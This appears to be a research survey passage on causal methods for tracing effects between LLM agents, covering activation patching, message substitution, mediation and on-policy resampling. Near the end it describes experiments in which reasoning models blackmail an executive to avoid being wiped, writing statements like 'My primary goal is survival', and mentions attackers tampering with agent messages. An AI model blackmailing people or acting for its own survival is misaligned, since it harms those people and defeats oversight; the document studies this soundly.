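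The receiver's response also depended on how the prompt presented the arguments. When the arguments came in a user's message, the model's activations at layer 25 were closer to the wrong answer than to the right one for 76% of questions. This rose to 98% when the chat template marked the arguments as the model's own earlier turns. An experiment that holds the message constant must therefore hold the whole prompt constant, including the role markers.

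### Two maps, one message between them

Patching the triage agent identifies components that change which message it writes, and patching the payment agent identifies components that make it respond differently to two given messages. One might want to connect these two sets of components and call them a circuit that runs through both models.

Inside a single model, a researcher can test such a line by blocking the path from one head to another and leaving the other paths open. There are no such separate paths between the two agents. If either of two heads in the triage agent can change the message to "refund allowed", the payment agent receives the same input whichever head made the change. No experiment could then connect one of those heads, rather than the other, to a particular head in the payment agent.

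The map of the receiver also holds only for the messages used to make it. Kumarappan and Mujoo instructed their three models to argue for a wrong answer and did not patch them. Patching one of those models might make it argue hesitantly or change the subject, and Llama might process that message in different layers. Tracing an effect through both models would require patching a jury model, sampling the arguments it then writes and repeating the receiver analysis on them.

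### When the message is not the only path

The composition formula assumes that the sender can affect the receiver only through the message. Shared files, memory and tools break this assumption, sometimes badly. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, had coding agents fix 304 real bugs in 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains of related bugs. They compared three starting points for each bug:

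| Repository | Conversation | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| contains the official fixes for earlier bugs | new | 58.9% |
| as the agent's own earlier fixes left it | new | 36.5% |
| as the agent's own earlier fixes left it | carried over | 36.9% |

These are averages over seven models and three ways of managing the context, and the success rate fell from the first row to the second in all 21 combinations. The inherited files lowered the success rate by 22.4 percentage points, even though the agent started each bug with no memory of the previous one. Carrying over the transcript changed the average by only 0.4 points. In one chain, an agent rewrote three files that the official fix had not changed. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed.

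The researchers kept only chains in which another model had fixed more than half the bugs when starting from the official fixes, which probably widened the gap somewhat. But a researcher who patched an agent during one bug fix, then passed only its closing message to a fresh agent with a clean repository, would miss all the damage in the files.

The formula holds again if the message M includes everything the receiver can read. For a coding agent, M then includes the repository, and do(M = m) means giving the receiver a copy of those files as well as the text.

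To check whether a patch affects later models only through the messages they receive, a researcher can run the whole pipeline with the patch, then pass the messages from that run to receivers in an unpatched pipeline. If the average outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, something besides the messages carries part of the effect. Matching averages are weaker evidence that no other path exists, because two hidden effects could cancel out.

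### Total, direct and indirect effects

When there is a second path, "the effect of the patch" can mean several different quantities. Suppose the triage agent can also mark a customer's record as verified. It never does so without the patch and always does so with it. The payment agent reads the record too, and after a mark it pays with probability 1.0 following "refund allowed" and 0.5 following "refund not allowed". Combining both kinds of message with both states of the record gives four payment rates:

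| | Messages from the unpatched agent | Messages from the patched agent |
|---|---|---|
| Record unmarked | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Record marked | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The total effect compares the patched pipeline with the unpatched one: 0.80 − 0.26 = 0.54.

The controlled direct effect is the patch's effect when the researcher fixes the text of the message. It is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 for "refund allowed" and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for "refund not allowed". If the patch acted only through the message, this effect would be zero for every text.

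The natural indirect effect is the patch's effect through the message alone, with the message changing as it would under the patch. Here it is 0.58 − 0.26 = 0.32 if the record stays unmarked and 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 if the record stays marked. The literature uses the term for both. Pearl's definition gives 0.32, but the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls 0.32 the pure indirect effect and 0.20 the natural indirect effect.

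The difference of −0.12 is the interaction between the two paths. The mark alone adds 0.34 and the messages alone add 0.32, but together they add only 0.54, because a payment agent that has seen the mark depends less on the message. Without a second path, the two rows of the table would be identical, and the total effect and both versions of the indirect effect would all equal 0.32.

### Interaction effects inside each model

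In a transformer, the residual stream carries other information around any component a researcher patches. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two common directions of patching therefore measure different things. Restoring a component in a corrupted run gives the pure indirect effect, while corrupting a component in a clean run gives that effect plus the interaction.

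The difference can be large. In one test case, GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Restoring attention head 9 in layer 9 raised the logit difference between the names by 2.575. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered it by only 0.294. The interaction was −2.281, and the head fell from first to twelfth place among the model's 144 heads. Several backup heads dropped even further, from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

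Scores for single heads don't predict the effect of a group either. Corrupting the 26 heads in this task's known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The remaining heads helped the model while the circuit was intact but pushed it toward the wrong name once the circuit was corrupted.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also show that the interaction can be no larger than the product of three things: how much the prompt change alters the component, how much it alters everything around the component, and how sharply the output curves in response. Prompts that differ in one small respect therefore produce little interaction, which explains why Vig and colleagues, who swapped a single pronoun, found almost none. The rankings from the two directions had a correlation of 0.996 on a task that changed one word from singular to plural, but 0.15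 on the names task in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts differed more.

This gives the message an advantage over any activation. If the message is the only path, replacing it involves no interaction with a second path. The components within each model still interact, and even effects that add exactly in the logits may not add in the payment rate. Suppose patches to two heads in the triage agent each add 1 to the logit difference between the messages, and both together add 2. The probability of "refund allowed" then rises from 0.20 to 0.40 with one patch and to 0.65 with both. Each patch alone raises the payment rate by about 0.164, but both together raise it by 0.359, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects.

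An experiment by Kumarappan and Mujoo shows the same thing in a receiver. On 50 questions, they compared prompts in which all three peers argued for the wrong answer with prompts in which one of them argued for the right one. That single dissenter raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.176 to 0.842. They then copied activations in layers 14 to 18 between the two conditions:

- Copying from the run with a dissenter into the run without one raised the probability by 0.423.
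- Copying in the opposite direction lowered it by 0.247.

They conclude that the state of these layers is both necessary and sufficient for the dissenter's effect. But the two patches account for only 64% and 37% of the 0.666 gap. By Vaidvanathan and colleagues' definitions, the interaction is 0.247 − 0.423 = −0.176. Reporting only one of the two results would make these layers look much more or much less important.

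### A gradient that stops at the sender

Patching every component of the sender and sampling messages each time takes a lot of compute. It takes less to use the identity from reinforcement learning, which multiplies each run's outcome by the gradient of the message's log-probability with respect to the sender's activation. The identity follows from differentiating the composition formula, where only the message probabilities depend on that activation.

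The product for a single run is called the score-function estimator. One backward pass through the sender computes it for all activations at once. The receiver only has to run forward, so it can be a model accessed through a company's API.

In the refund example, take the slope with respect to the logit difference between the two messages. Without the patch, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.8 for "refund allowed" and −0.2 for "refund not allowed". A run contributes that number if the payment agent pays and 0 if it doesn't:

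0.18 × 0.8 + 0.08 × (−0.2) = 0.128

Here 0.18 and 0.08 are the shares of all runs in which the agent pays after each message. The patch raises the logit difference by 1.79, so the slope gives an estimated effect of 1.79 × 0.128 = 0.23. The true effect is larger, 0.32, because the slope gets steeper as the logit difference rises.

This estimate has high variance. In this example, the single-run values have a standard deviation of 0.32, two and a half times the slope. Longer messages increase the variance much further, because the gradient of a message's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the message has 199 more tokens that the payment agent ignores, and the same activation shifts each of them independently, with the same probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The slope is still 0.128, but the standard deviation rises to about 2.9.

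Subtracting a typical outcome from Y before multiplying reduces the noise without changing the average. In the two-message example, subtracting the average payment rate of 0.26 halves the variance. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, used a similar correction when training agents to hold more varied conversations. They sampled six candidate messages from the same point in a dialogue and subtracted the group's average reward from each message's reward.

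### Steering every agent in a running conversation

Kong and colleagues also intervened on activations while a multi-agent system was running. In their simulations, three copies of a model talked for at least 200 rounds without a set topic. Each agent saw the recent dialogue and passages retrieved from its own long-term memory. The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of the text stayed close to where the conversation had started, as measured by comparing embeddings of successive stretches.

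One possible cause was that the agents agreed with each other too readily. To test this, the researchers used 2,000 examples to find a direction in layer 20 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that separated answers that matched a person's stated views from answers that did not. On 300 other examples, the model favored the matching answers by an average log-probability difference of 1.529. Steering against the direction lowered this to 0.632. Stronger steering lowered it to 0.244 but made the text less coherent, so they used the milder setting. In three 200-round conversations, the steered agents showed no reliable gain in diversity of meaning.

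This estimates a total effect. Every agent was steered, each both sent and received messages, and an agent's past messages could return through memory. The null result therefore has several possible explanations. Steering may have changed the agents' benchmark answers but not what they said in open conversation. It may have changed their messages without changing how the others replied. Three conversations may also have been too few to detect a modest gain. Steering only one agent and passing its messages to unsteered agents, with their memories held fixed, would separate the first two explanations.

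## What does swapping the message itself show?

A researcher who wants to know what the payment agent does with a message can leave both models' activations alone and change the text. In message substitution, the researcher replaces the message at the text boundary and runs the receiver on the replacement. In the notation of the refund pipeline, the effect of replacing message m with m′ is

E[Y | do(M = m′)] − E[Y | do(M = m)]

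for the same request. This is the text-level counterpart of activation patching, but it requires neither matching token positions nor access to either model's internals.

Swapping a message locates a cause less precisely than activation patching does. A patch can single out one attention head, while a swap tests a whole message or, at best, a span such as one sentence. If the swap changes the payment, the researcher still doesn't know which component of the triage agent produced the decisive words, or which component of the payment agent responded to them.

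### Five replacements

The choice of replacement determines which question the experiment answers.

| Replacement | What changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Everything the sender contributed | Does it matter whether the sender writes at all? |
| Other-example message (same sender, different task) | The content about this task | Does the receiver use that content? |
| Paraphrase | The wording | Does the receiver respond to wording as well as meaning? |
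| Edited claim | One statement | Does that statement affect the outcome? |
| Same words, different speaker | The label on the text | Does the apparent source matter? |

Paraphrases also provide a baseline for edits that change a claim, because those edits change the wording too. If paraphrasing "refund allowed" shifts the payment rate by 2 percentage points and changing the verdict shifts it by 80, wording explains little of the second shift.

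Any of these replacements can be text that the sender would never have produced in its situation, a problem that needs its own treatment.

### Why silence is a poor baseline

Comparing a message with no message can show that an exchange helps the receiver, but not why. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* points out that the receiver can do better because the sender passed on useful content, because the exchange added computation, or because the receiver got to reuse context.

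Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, removed one of these explanations. Three copies of Qwen3-4B answered each question independently, and the researchers froze those answers. One copy then reconsidered its answer, with or without a message from another copy. The receiver got its second attempt even in the no-message condition, so the second attempt alone cannot explain a difference between conditions. On medical exam questions where exactly one of the two copies had been right, the results were:

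| What the receiver gets | Wrong receiver corrects itself (sender right) | Right receiver keeps its answer (sender wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| Sender's answer | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| Sender's answer and reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% |

Fuller messages helped the receiver more when the sender was right and hurt it more when the sender was wrong. When the message included the sender's reasoning, the receiver ended up with the sender's answer in 93 of 116 cases where the sender was right and 67 of 116 where it was wrong. A receiver that always copied the sender would score 100% and 0% in the two columns, and one that never changed its answer would score 0% and 100%.

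These opposite effects nearly cancel in the average. Over 720 revisions, the receiver was right only with the full message in 86 cases and right only without it in 75. A researcher who looked at accuracy alone would see a gain of 11 answers and might conclude that the messages hardly mattered. (Some of the 161 changes are probably due to chance, since the receiver samples its answers.)

Li and colleagues also checked whether a bare answer is a better message than full reasoning or only has a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose a researcher sends the full message to a random 32% of receivers and nothing to the rest. By the figures in the table, that would preserve 80.2% of the right answers, the same as sending bare answers, and correct about 31% of the wrong ones, compared with 38.8% for bare answers. The confidence interval for this difference included zero on all four of their benchmarks.

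*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes another problem with empty messages. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so a receiver that has always had messages may fail without them, even if they never contained anything useful. If a payment agent's prompt has a heading for the triage report but nothing under it, the agent might refuse to pay because something seems to have gone wrong.

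The other-example control deals with both problems. The receiver gets a real message from the same sender, in the usual format and at a typical length, but written for a different task. Suppose the payment agent pays in 20% of runs without a message, in 60% with a report about another customer, and in 70% with the report about this one. The correct report raises the payment rate by 50 points, but a report about another customer already raises it by 40. Only the remaining 10 points depend on what the triage agent wrote for this request.

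Those 10 points may overstate how useful the right report is. The payment agent may refuse because the swapped report names the wrong customer. A swap can also understate the report's usefulness if the replacement happens to fit. If the triage agent writes only "refund allowed" or "refund not allowed", its message about another eligible customer is identical, so the swap changes nothing even though the payment agent follows every message it gets. Researchers therefore need to draw replacements from many tasks and record which ones had the same answer as the original.

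### Signaling and listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two conditions for communication. Positive signaling means that a sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that some message changes the receiver's behavior compared with an empty message. The refund pipeline has both, and the patch would have no effect on payment if either were missing.

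An agent can send informative messages that its partner ignores. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to play games with payoffs redrawn every round. The two agents exchanged symbols before acting, and each agent's symbol predicted that agent's next action. Mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, was about 0.20 between symbol and action in the smallest games and close to zero for random symbols. Anyone reading the logs would have concluded that the agents were announcing their plans.

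But in 89% of those games, and 99.9% of the largest ones, changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other agent's choice. The researchers then retrained the agents and replaced every symbol with a random one before it reached the other agent. The dependence between symbol and action stayed at about 0.20, although the symbols could no longer help the agents. This happened because the same hidden layers produced both the action and the symbol, so the two were related by accident. When separate networks produced them, the dependence fell to 0.03.

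Listening can also occur without signaling. If the triage agent picked its verdict by tossing a coin, the payment agent might still follow it nine times in ten.

Both conditions can hold without the sender's state affecting the payment agent. The state may change only whether the message says "allowed" or "approved", which the payment agent treats alike, even though it would respond to a negative verdict. An experiment therefore has to vary the message in the same way the sender's state does.

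Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) propose a measure with this property in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compare the receiver's behavior after the actual message with its average behavior over the messages that the sender might have sent instead:

influence of m = sum over y of P(y | do(M = m)) · log₂[P(y | do(M = m)) / P(y)]

Here y is the receiver's action, and P(y) averages over the possible messages, weighted by how likely the sender is to send each one. For the unpatched triage agent, the average payment rate is 0.26. "Refund allowed" then has an influence of 1.32 bits, and the more common "refund not allowed" has 0.12. The mean influence, with the same weights, is 0.36 bits, which is the mutual information between message and payment for that request. If the triage agent almost never wrote "refund allowed", this mean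 would be close to zero, however strongly the payment agent would respond to it. The measure therefore depends on both agents, unlike the difference between payment rates of 0.9 and 0.1, which depends only on the receiver.

The comparison has to hold the situation fixed. Lowe and colleagues give the example of a receiver that always picks the best reply to an announced move. When the payoffs change every round, the best reply to the same announcement can change too. Pooling all rounds then makes the receiver's actions look unrelated to the message, even though it uses the message every time.

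Tests on logged conversations between language models need similar caution. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) measured whether agents' decisions in games depended on the most frequent number in the message they had received. As a baseline, it reassigned whole message streams between runs, applying the other-example idea to records instead of new runs. Numbers written by agents were significantly associated with decisions in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game and personality in one setting and in 23 of 57 in another. Injected noise reached significance in 3 of 53 combinations, about the rate expected by chance, which makes it unlikely that just any number would produce these associations. But in repeated games, an agent's message and its partner's next move may both reflect earlier rounds. Shuffling records does not rule this out, whereas rerunning the receiver from the same point with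 a different message would.

A receiver can also take in a message but fail to act on it. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) uses replay with a fixed message to separate recovering the content from converting it into an action. If the payment agent can correctly state that the refund is allowed but still doesn't pay, a test that looks only at payments would show no sign that it took in the message. Editing the triage agent's message would not fix this.

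### The same words from a different speaker

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, kept a wrong claim byte-for-byte identical and changed only its apparent source. They inserted an error such as "5 × 16 = 96" into a model's reasoning and used only the problems where the model continued without correcting it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim as a user's message, a calculator tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. A judge model recorded whether the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

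The study covered 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each. In ten combinations, at least one external label produced a significant improvement, and the best label raised the correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. For Llama-3.3-70B on math, the rate rose from 0% to 86.7% with the memory label but only to 3.3% with the tool label. On logic puzzles, the same model did best with the user label.

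Repeating the claim also draws attention to it, so part of the effect might have nothing to do with the speaker. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-72B. When they repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, the correction rate rose by only 6.7 points, which was not significant. They also varied the packaging step by step:

| How the claim appears | Correction rate |
|---|---|
| Only in the original reasoning | 16.7% |
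| Repeated in brackets | 33.3% |
| Repeated after "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| Repeated inside a neutral tag | 40.0% |
| Repeated as a memory entry | 70.0% |

Of the 53.3 points between the first and last rows, 23.3 therefore come from setting the claim apart and 30 from labeling it as memory. When the researchers paraphrased the audit instruction in five ways, the advantage of the memory label ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 points, so an experiment with a single phrasing could have given a result anywhere in that range.

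The conclusion is also limited because the label changed whether the model pointed out the mistake but had no significant effect on whether the final answer was right. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error.

In a separate test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat its memory as true raised the rate for outside claims to 70%. These results, like Kumarappan and Mujoo's with Llama, suggest that a replacement message has to go into the same slot as the original. Otherwise, the experiment changes both the text and its apparent source.

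### Planting errors in a network of agents

With more than two agents, a replaced message can reach the final answer by several routes, and other agents can correct it on the way. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how this depends on which agents read which others' messages. Six GPT-3.5 agents answered multiple-choice questions in arrangements that ranged from a chain to a fully connected network. On 500 questions the system had answered correctly, the researchers made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the final answer became wrong. On 500 questions it had answered incorrectly, they gave one agent the right answer and checked whether the final answer became right.

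Planted errors had up to 19% less effect in the chain than in the full network. Planted right answers also had more effect in the full network, by 10.5%. Accuracy was highest in networks of intermediate density. Both percentages are based on a score that divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of connections. This multiplies the effect of an agent with five connections by about 0.45 and that of an agent at the end of a chain by 1, so the score understates how much more often a single agent changes the outcome in a dense network.

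The intervention was also less precise than a message swap, because the researchers changed the agent's prompt and the agent then wrote its own message. The result measures the effect of an instruction to be wrong, averaged over whatever arguments GPT-3.5 produced. The score compares the new run with the original one, so it counts any answer that would have changed on an ordinary rerun as an effect.

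In *CAM*, Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) replaced the text directly and in smaller pieces. They studied MetaGPT, a system in which agents with roles such as product manager pass documents to one another before writing a program. They divided these documents into 12 fields, including the requirement statement, the data structures and the list of required packages. For problems the system had solved, they had a language model rewrite one or more fields to contain a realistic mistake, then ran the system again.

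The researchers had considered deleting fields or scrambling them at random, but deletion removes information without resembling a plausible failure, and random edits can produce nonsense. The choice affects how to interpret the results, because a later agent may easily work out a missing package list but be misled by a wrong one. In a manual check of 100 rewritten fields, 99 fitted their context and contained a realistic error.

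Because later agents often repair earlier mistakes, the researchers also searched for combinations of one to five fields that broke the program only when all of them were wrong. The requirement statement was the only field in 97.1% of the critical combinations that included it. The choice of programming language was the only field in 21.2% of its combinations, so swapping one field at a time would have missed the other 78.8%, where it mattered only together with other fields.

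The resulting ranking was useful for repairs. The researchers took 18 failed problems from each of 12 combinations of model and benchmark and improved three fields by hand. This fixed 73.6% of the programs when they chose the three top-ranked fields and 27.8% when they chose fields at random. That is good evidence that the ranking identifies influential text, but weaker evidence about the order of the fields, because the rewriting model may not have made equally serious mistakes in each one. For example, a wrong requirement statement changes the whole task, while a wrong package name may affect only one line.

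### One swap changes several properties

The unequal mistakes are an example of a general difficulty, the bundling problem. Two messages that differ in one interesting property usually differ in others too. Li and colleagues point out that when they added reasoning to a bare answer, they also made the message much longer. The swap correctly measures the effect of sending one text instead of the other, but it doesn't show which difference caused it.

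Suppose a researcher replaces "The refund is probably allowed" with "The refund is definitely allowed, because the item arrived broken", and the payment rate rises from 0.40 to 0.75. It would be tempting to credit the reason. Testing all four combinations might show this:

| | "Probably" | "Definitely" |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Verdict and reason | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The reason adds 0.05 and the confident tone adds 0.30. This design works for properties that the researcher has thought of and can vary separately.

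Researchers can use filler to keep an agent's history the same length when they replace part of it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists replacements with the same number of tokens and turns as one of four ways to alter what an agent sees of its past. In an experiment the paper cites, a model cooperated 6.9% of the time in a repeated social dilemma. When researchers replaced part of its record with synthetic cooperative rounds, cooperation rose to 97.4%. The length of the history alone therefore did not explain the lack of cooperation.

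Social scientists face the same problem when they study how people respond to texts. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) reviews this work, including methods for finding influential features in a collection of texts and for isolating the effect of one linguistic property from the rest. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) develops a method that uses a language model's internals. Its example is a survey experiment by Fong and Grimmer on American support for the Hong Kong protesters. About 4,000 respondents in two waves each read a short, randomly assembled text, one of more than 500,000 possible combinations, and rated their support from 0 to 100. Nakamura and Imai wanted to estimate the effect of one argument, that the United States had committed itself by law to Hong Kong's autonomy.

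Random assignment ensures that respondents who read this argument resemble those who did not. It doesn't ensure that the rest of the text is the same. Call the argument W and the other influential features of the text U. If researchers could measure U, they could compare texts with and without the argument at equal values of U and average:

effect of W = average over U of (E[Y | W = 1, U] − E[Y | W = 0, U])

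Nobody has a list of everything in U, so Nakamura and Imai estimate it. They have an open language model generate or reproduce each text and save the model's internal representation of it. A neural network then learns a short summary of that representation, which they call a deconfounder, to stand in for U. Their full method does this sentence by sentence, and they found that the argument's effect depended on where it appeared in the text.

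The method rests on assumptions that carry over to agents in different ways:

- **Random assignment.** Logs violate it, but sampling many messages for one request and giving each to a fresh payment agent satisfies it for that request.
- **No spillover.** One reader's text must not affect another reader's response. Payment agents with a shared memory would break this.
- **Separability.** It must be possible to change W without changing U. Nakamura and Imai note that this fails for a passage's ideological orientation, since changing it necessarily changes rhetoric and content as well. Those changes then belong to the treatment.
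- **Overlap.** Both values of W must occur alongside every relevant value of U. If the triage agent gives a reason only when it is certain, no statistical adjustment can separate the two. Where earlier sentences nearly determine later ones, Nakamura and Imai weaken this requirement by changing how likely a feature is to appear instead of forcing it to appear.

Adding a reason necessarily adds words, so the extra words are part of the treatment. A researcher who pads the shorter message with filler instead estimates the effect of a reason compared with filler.

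The approach is convenient for agents when the sender has open weights, because the researcher can save the sender's own representations instead of having another model reproduce its messages. The researcher uses these representations only to describe the messages and does not copy them into the receiver. But the estimate depends on how well the learned summary captures the message. If the summary misses the confident tone, the estimated effect of the reason will include the effect of the tone.

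The receiver's output is often text too, and you can't subtract one reply from another. Wibisono and Wang therefore use a function g to score each text between 0 and 1, for example for formality, and measure the effect as the difference in average scores. When the researcher doesn't know what to look for, their method searches for the g with the largest difference between the two conditions. It can simultaneously search for the feature of the first text that most changes the second. With enough candidate functions, some will separate two small sets of replies by luck, so a feature found this way needs testing on runs not used in the search.

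## How can a replacement message be one that the sender could have written?

Suppose the triage agent always writes two dry sentences that cite the refund policy, and a researcher replaces its report with "Definitely pay this one!" The payment agent might ignore the message or request a proper report. That response would be poor evidence of what happens when the triage agent reaches the opposite verdict, because the triage agent would give that verdict in its usual two sentences.

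*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls replacement text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the text before it, and off-policy otherwise. For a message between agents, the text before it is everything the sender has read. A message taken from another example is therefore usually off-policy, because the sender wrote it about a different customer.

A property such as "approves the refund" covers many possible messages. An on-policy experiment weights them by how often the sender would write each one. For a property C, the average outcome is

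sum over messages m with C of P(M = m | M has C) · E[Y | do(M = m)]

A handwritten message puts all the weight on a single text, which the sender might never write.

### Inserted doubts that fit and inserted doubts that don't

Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters within a single model's reasoning. In their main scenario, a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 pm. In some runs, the model threatens to expose him. The researchers collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, then ran 100 rollouts from each sentence to see how the outcome depended on it.

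The researchers then inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took others from other models' reasoning and from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For the on-policy version, they sampled many candidate sentences at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

The off-policy sentences mostly changed the rate of blackmail by close to zero. The resampled ones had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail entirely in some cases. A second scenario, in which the model could report the executive's misconduct, gave similar results. The researchers also classified how the text right around each insertion changed:

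| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. For blackmail, resampled sentences changed the plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the others, a much smaller gap than in final outcomes. Perhaps the models changed their plans after an off-policy sentence and later returned to the original ones.

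Resampled sentences may also work better because of their content. One handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could go almost anywhere. A resampled one, "However, that's speculative", came directly after a speculative plan and criticized it. The researchers also had an agent construct insertions with access to the model's token probabilities, and these still had less effect than resampled ones. They conclude that a sentence has to match the model's distribution and that high token probabilities alone are not enough, but the resampled sentences might also have had more effect because their criticism fit the context better.

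On math problems, the models ignored 9.2% of handwritten insertions and 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does.

### Unlikely text can still have a large effect

Okcu and colleagues inserted one templated sentence into the reasoning of their grid-navigating agent, announcing a double-check and then naming the agent's second choice as the correct move. When the agent had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, the insertion switched its preferred action every time. At 0.95 or above, it did so in 62.5% of cases. The researchers used a neutral sentence of similar form as a control and attribute the effect mainly to the inserted sentence's content.

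This template is no more natural than "But I'm not sure", but it names the action. The researchers also made the agent choose immediately, so it had no chance to reason its way back. Both differences could explain why their off-policy sentence had a much larger effect than those of Macar and colleagues.

Task difficulty matters too. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The grade-school math had received different edits from the other two sets, so they also applied its numerical edits to multistep arithmetic from the hardest set, where the error rate was 64.5%.

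Scoring errors account for part of the 40.9%. Two people checked a random sample by hand and found a rate of 24% on the hardest set, where the automatic labels had given 44%. The rate was 15% on exam questions and zero on grade-school math, so it was still higher on harder sets. A payment agent may ignore an odd message about an easy case because it can handle the case without the message.

Reasoning models are good at recovering from edits to their chain of thought. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning by nine models and edited it in seven ways. The edits included a false fact, a wrong step, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. In nearly every case, most continuations still reached the right answer on problems that all the models could solve, though the smallest model did worse.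 Recovering from the Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model, which a researcher who recorded only final answers would miss.

Paraphrasing preserved the meaning but caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. Normally about 15% of a model's sentences expressed doubt about its earlier reasoning, but after a paraphrase only about 8% did. The paraphrasing model had apparently removed the hedges, and the original model continued in the more confident style. The paraphrase also replaced all the reasoning up to that point, while the other edits changed only the last step, so the edits differed in how much text the original model hadn't written. A paraphrase by another model is therefore a doubtful baseline for wording. New samples from the sender that give the same verdict vary the wording but keep the sender's style.

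### When an off-policy message is the right choice

Jia and Mu defend their unnatural edits by pointing out that deployed models often continue from text they did not write, such as tool results, retrieved documents, a sub-agent's reasoning or an attacker's insertions. In those cases, the researcher wants to know how the model responds to foreign text.

The same applies to the refund pipeline. If an attacker could tamper with the triage report, the replacement should look like something an attacker would write, even if the triage agent would be unlikely to write it. If a software fault could cut the report in half, the replacement should be half a report. But neither experiment estimates what would happen if the triage agent reached a different conclusion.

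### Resampling until the sender writes it

The most direct way to get an on-policy message uses only the sender:

1. Run the triage agent many times on the same request, with its usual instructions and sampling settings.
2. Label each message, for example as an approval or a refusal, without looking at what the payment agent does with it.
3. Keep the messages with the wanted property.
4. Give each of them to a fresh payment agent along with the original request.

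Resampling the sender until its message has the desired property keeps the sender and its whole input fixed. If the property has probability p, each usable message takes about 1/p draws. The triage agent approves the refund with probability 0.2, so collecting 50 approvals takes about 250 runs. A 95% chance of getting at least one usable message requires about 3/p draws, or 3,000 when p is 0.001. If 1,000 draws produce no approval, the probability of approval is very likely below 0.3%, and reporting that may be more useful than writing an approval by hand.

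The kept messages share the wanted property, but they also share whatever tends to accompany it. Suppose that 80% of the triage agent's approvals mention a damaged item, while only 10% of its refusals do, and that the payment rates are as follows:

| | Damage mentioned | Damage not mentioned | Average over the sender's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund allowed | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Refund not allowed | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

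Resampling gives an effect of 0.80, but the verdict changes the payment rate by only 0.67 among messages that mention damage and 0.62 among the rest. The 0.80 correctly measures the effect of this sender approving instead of refusing, but it is too high as an estimate of the effect of the verdict alone.

Selection can also skew averages across requests. If the probability of approval is 0.9 for one request and 0.01 for another, 100 draws on each produce about 90 approvals for the first and one for the second. A pooled average would then reflect almost entirely the first request. Averaging within each request before combining the results avoids this.

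### Content that comes back after removal

Resampling can also remove a statement, but a model may make it again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues call this tendency "resilience". To measure it, they resample the reasoning from the target sentence onward and find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target. If the two are similar enough, the content has returned, so they resample again from that new sentence. The resilience score is the number of rounds before the content no longer returns.

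They applied this to the blackmail traces, where the models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." These statements had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. The researchers then used the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare the distribution of outcomes with a sentence present against the distribution in rollouts where its content never returned. The divergence was only about 0.001 to 0.003 for statements about survival, and larger for sentences that formed a plan. A simpler test, which replaced each sentence once and ignored whether its content came back, gave similar scores to all types of sentence.

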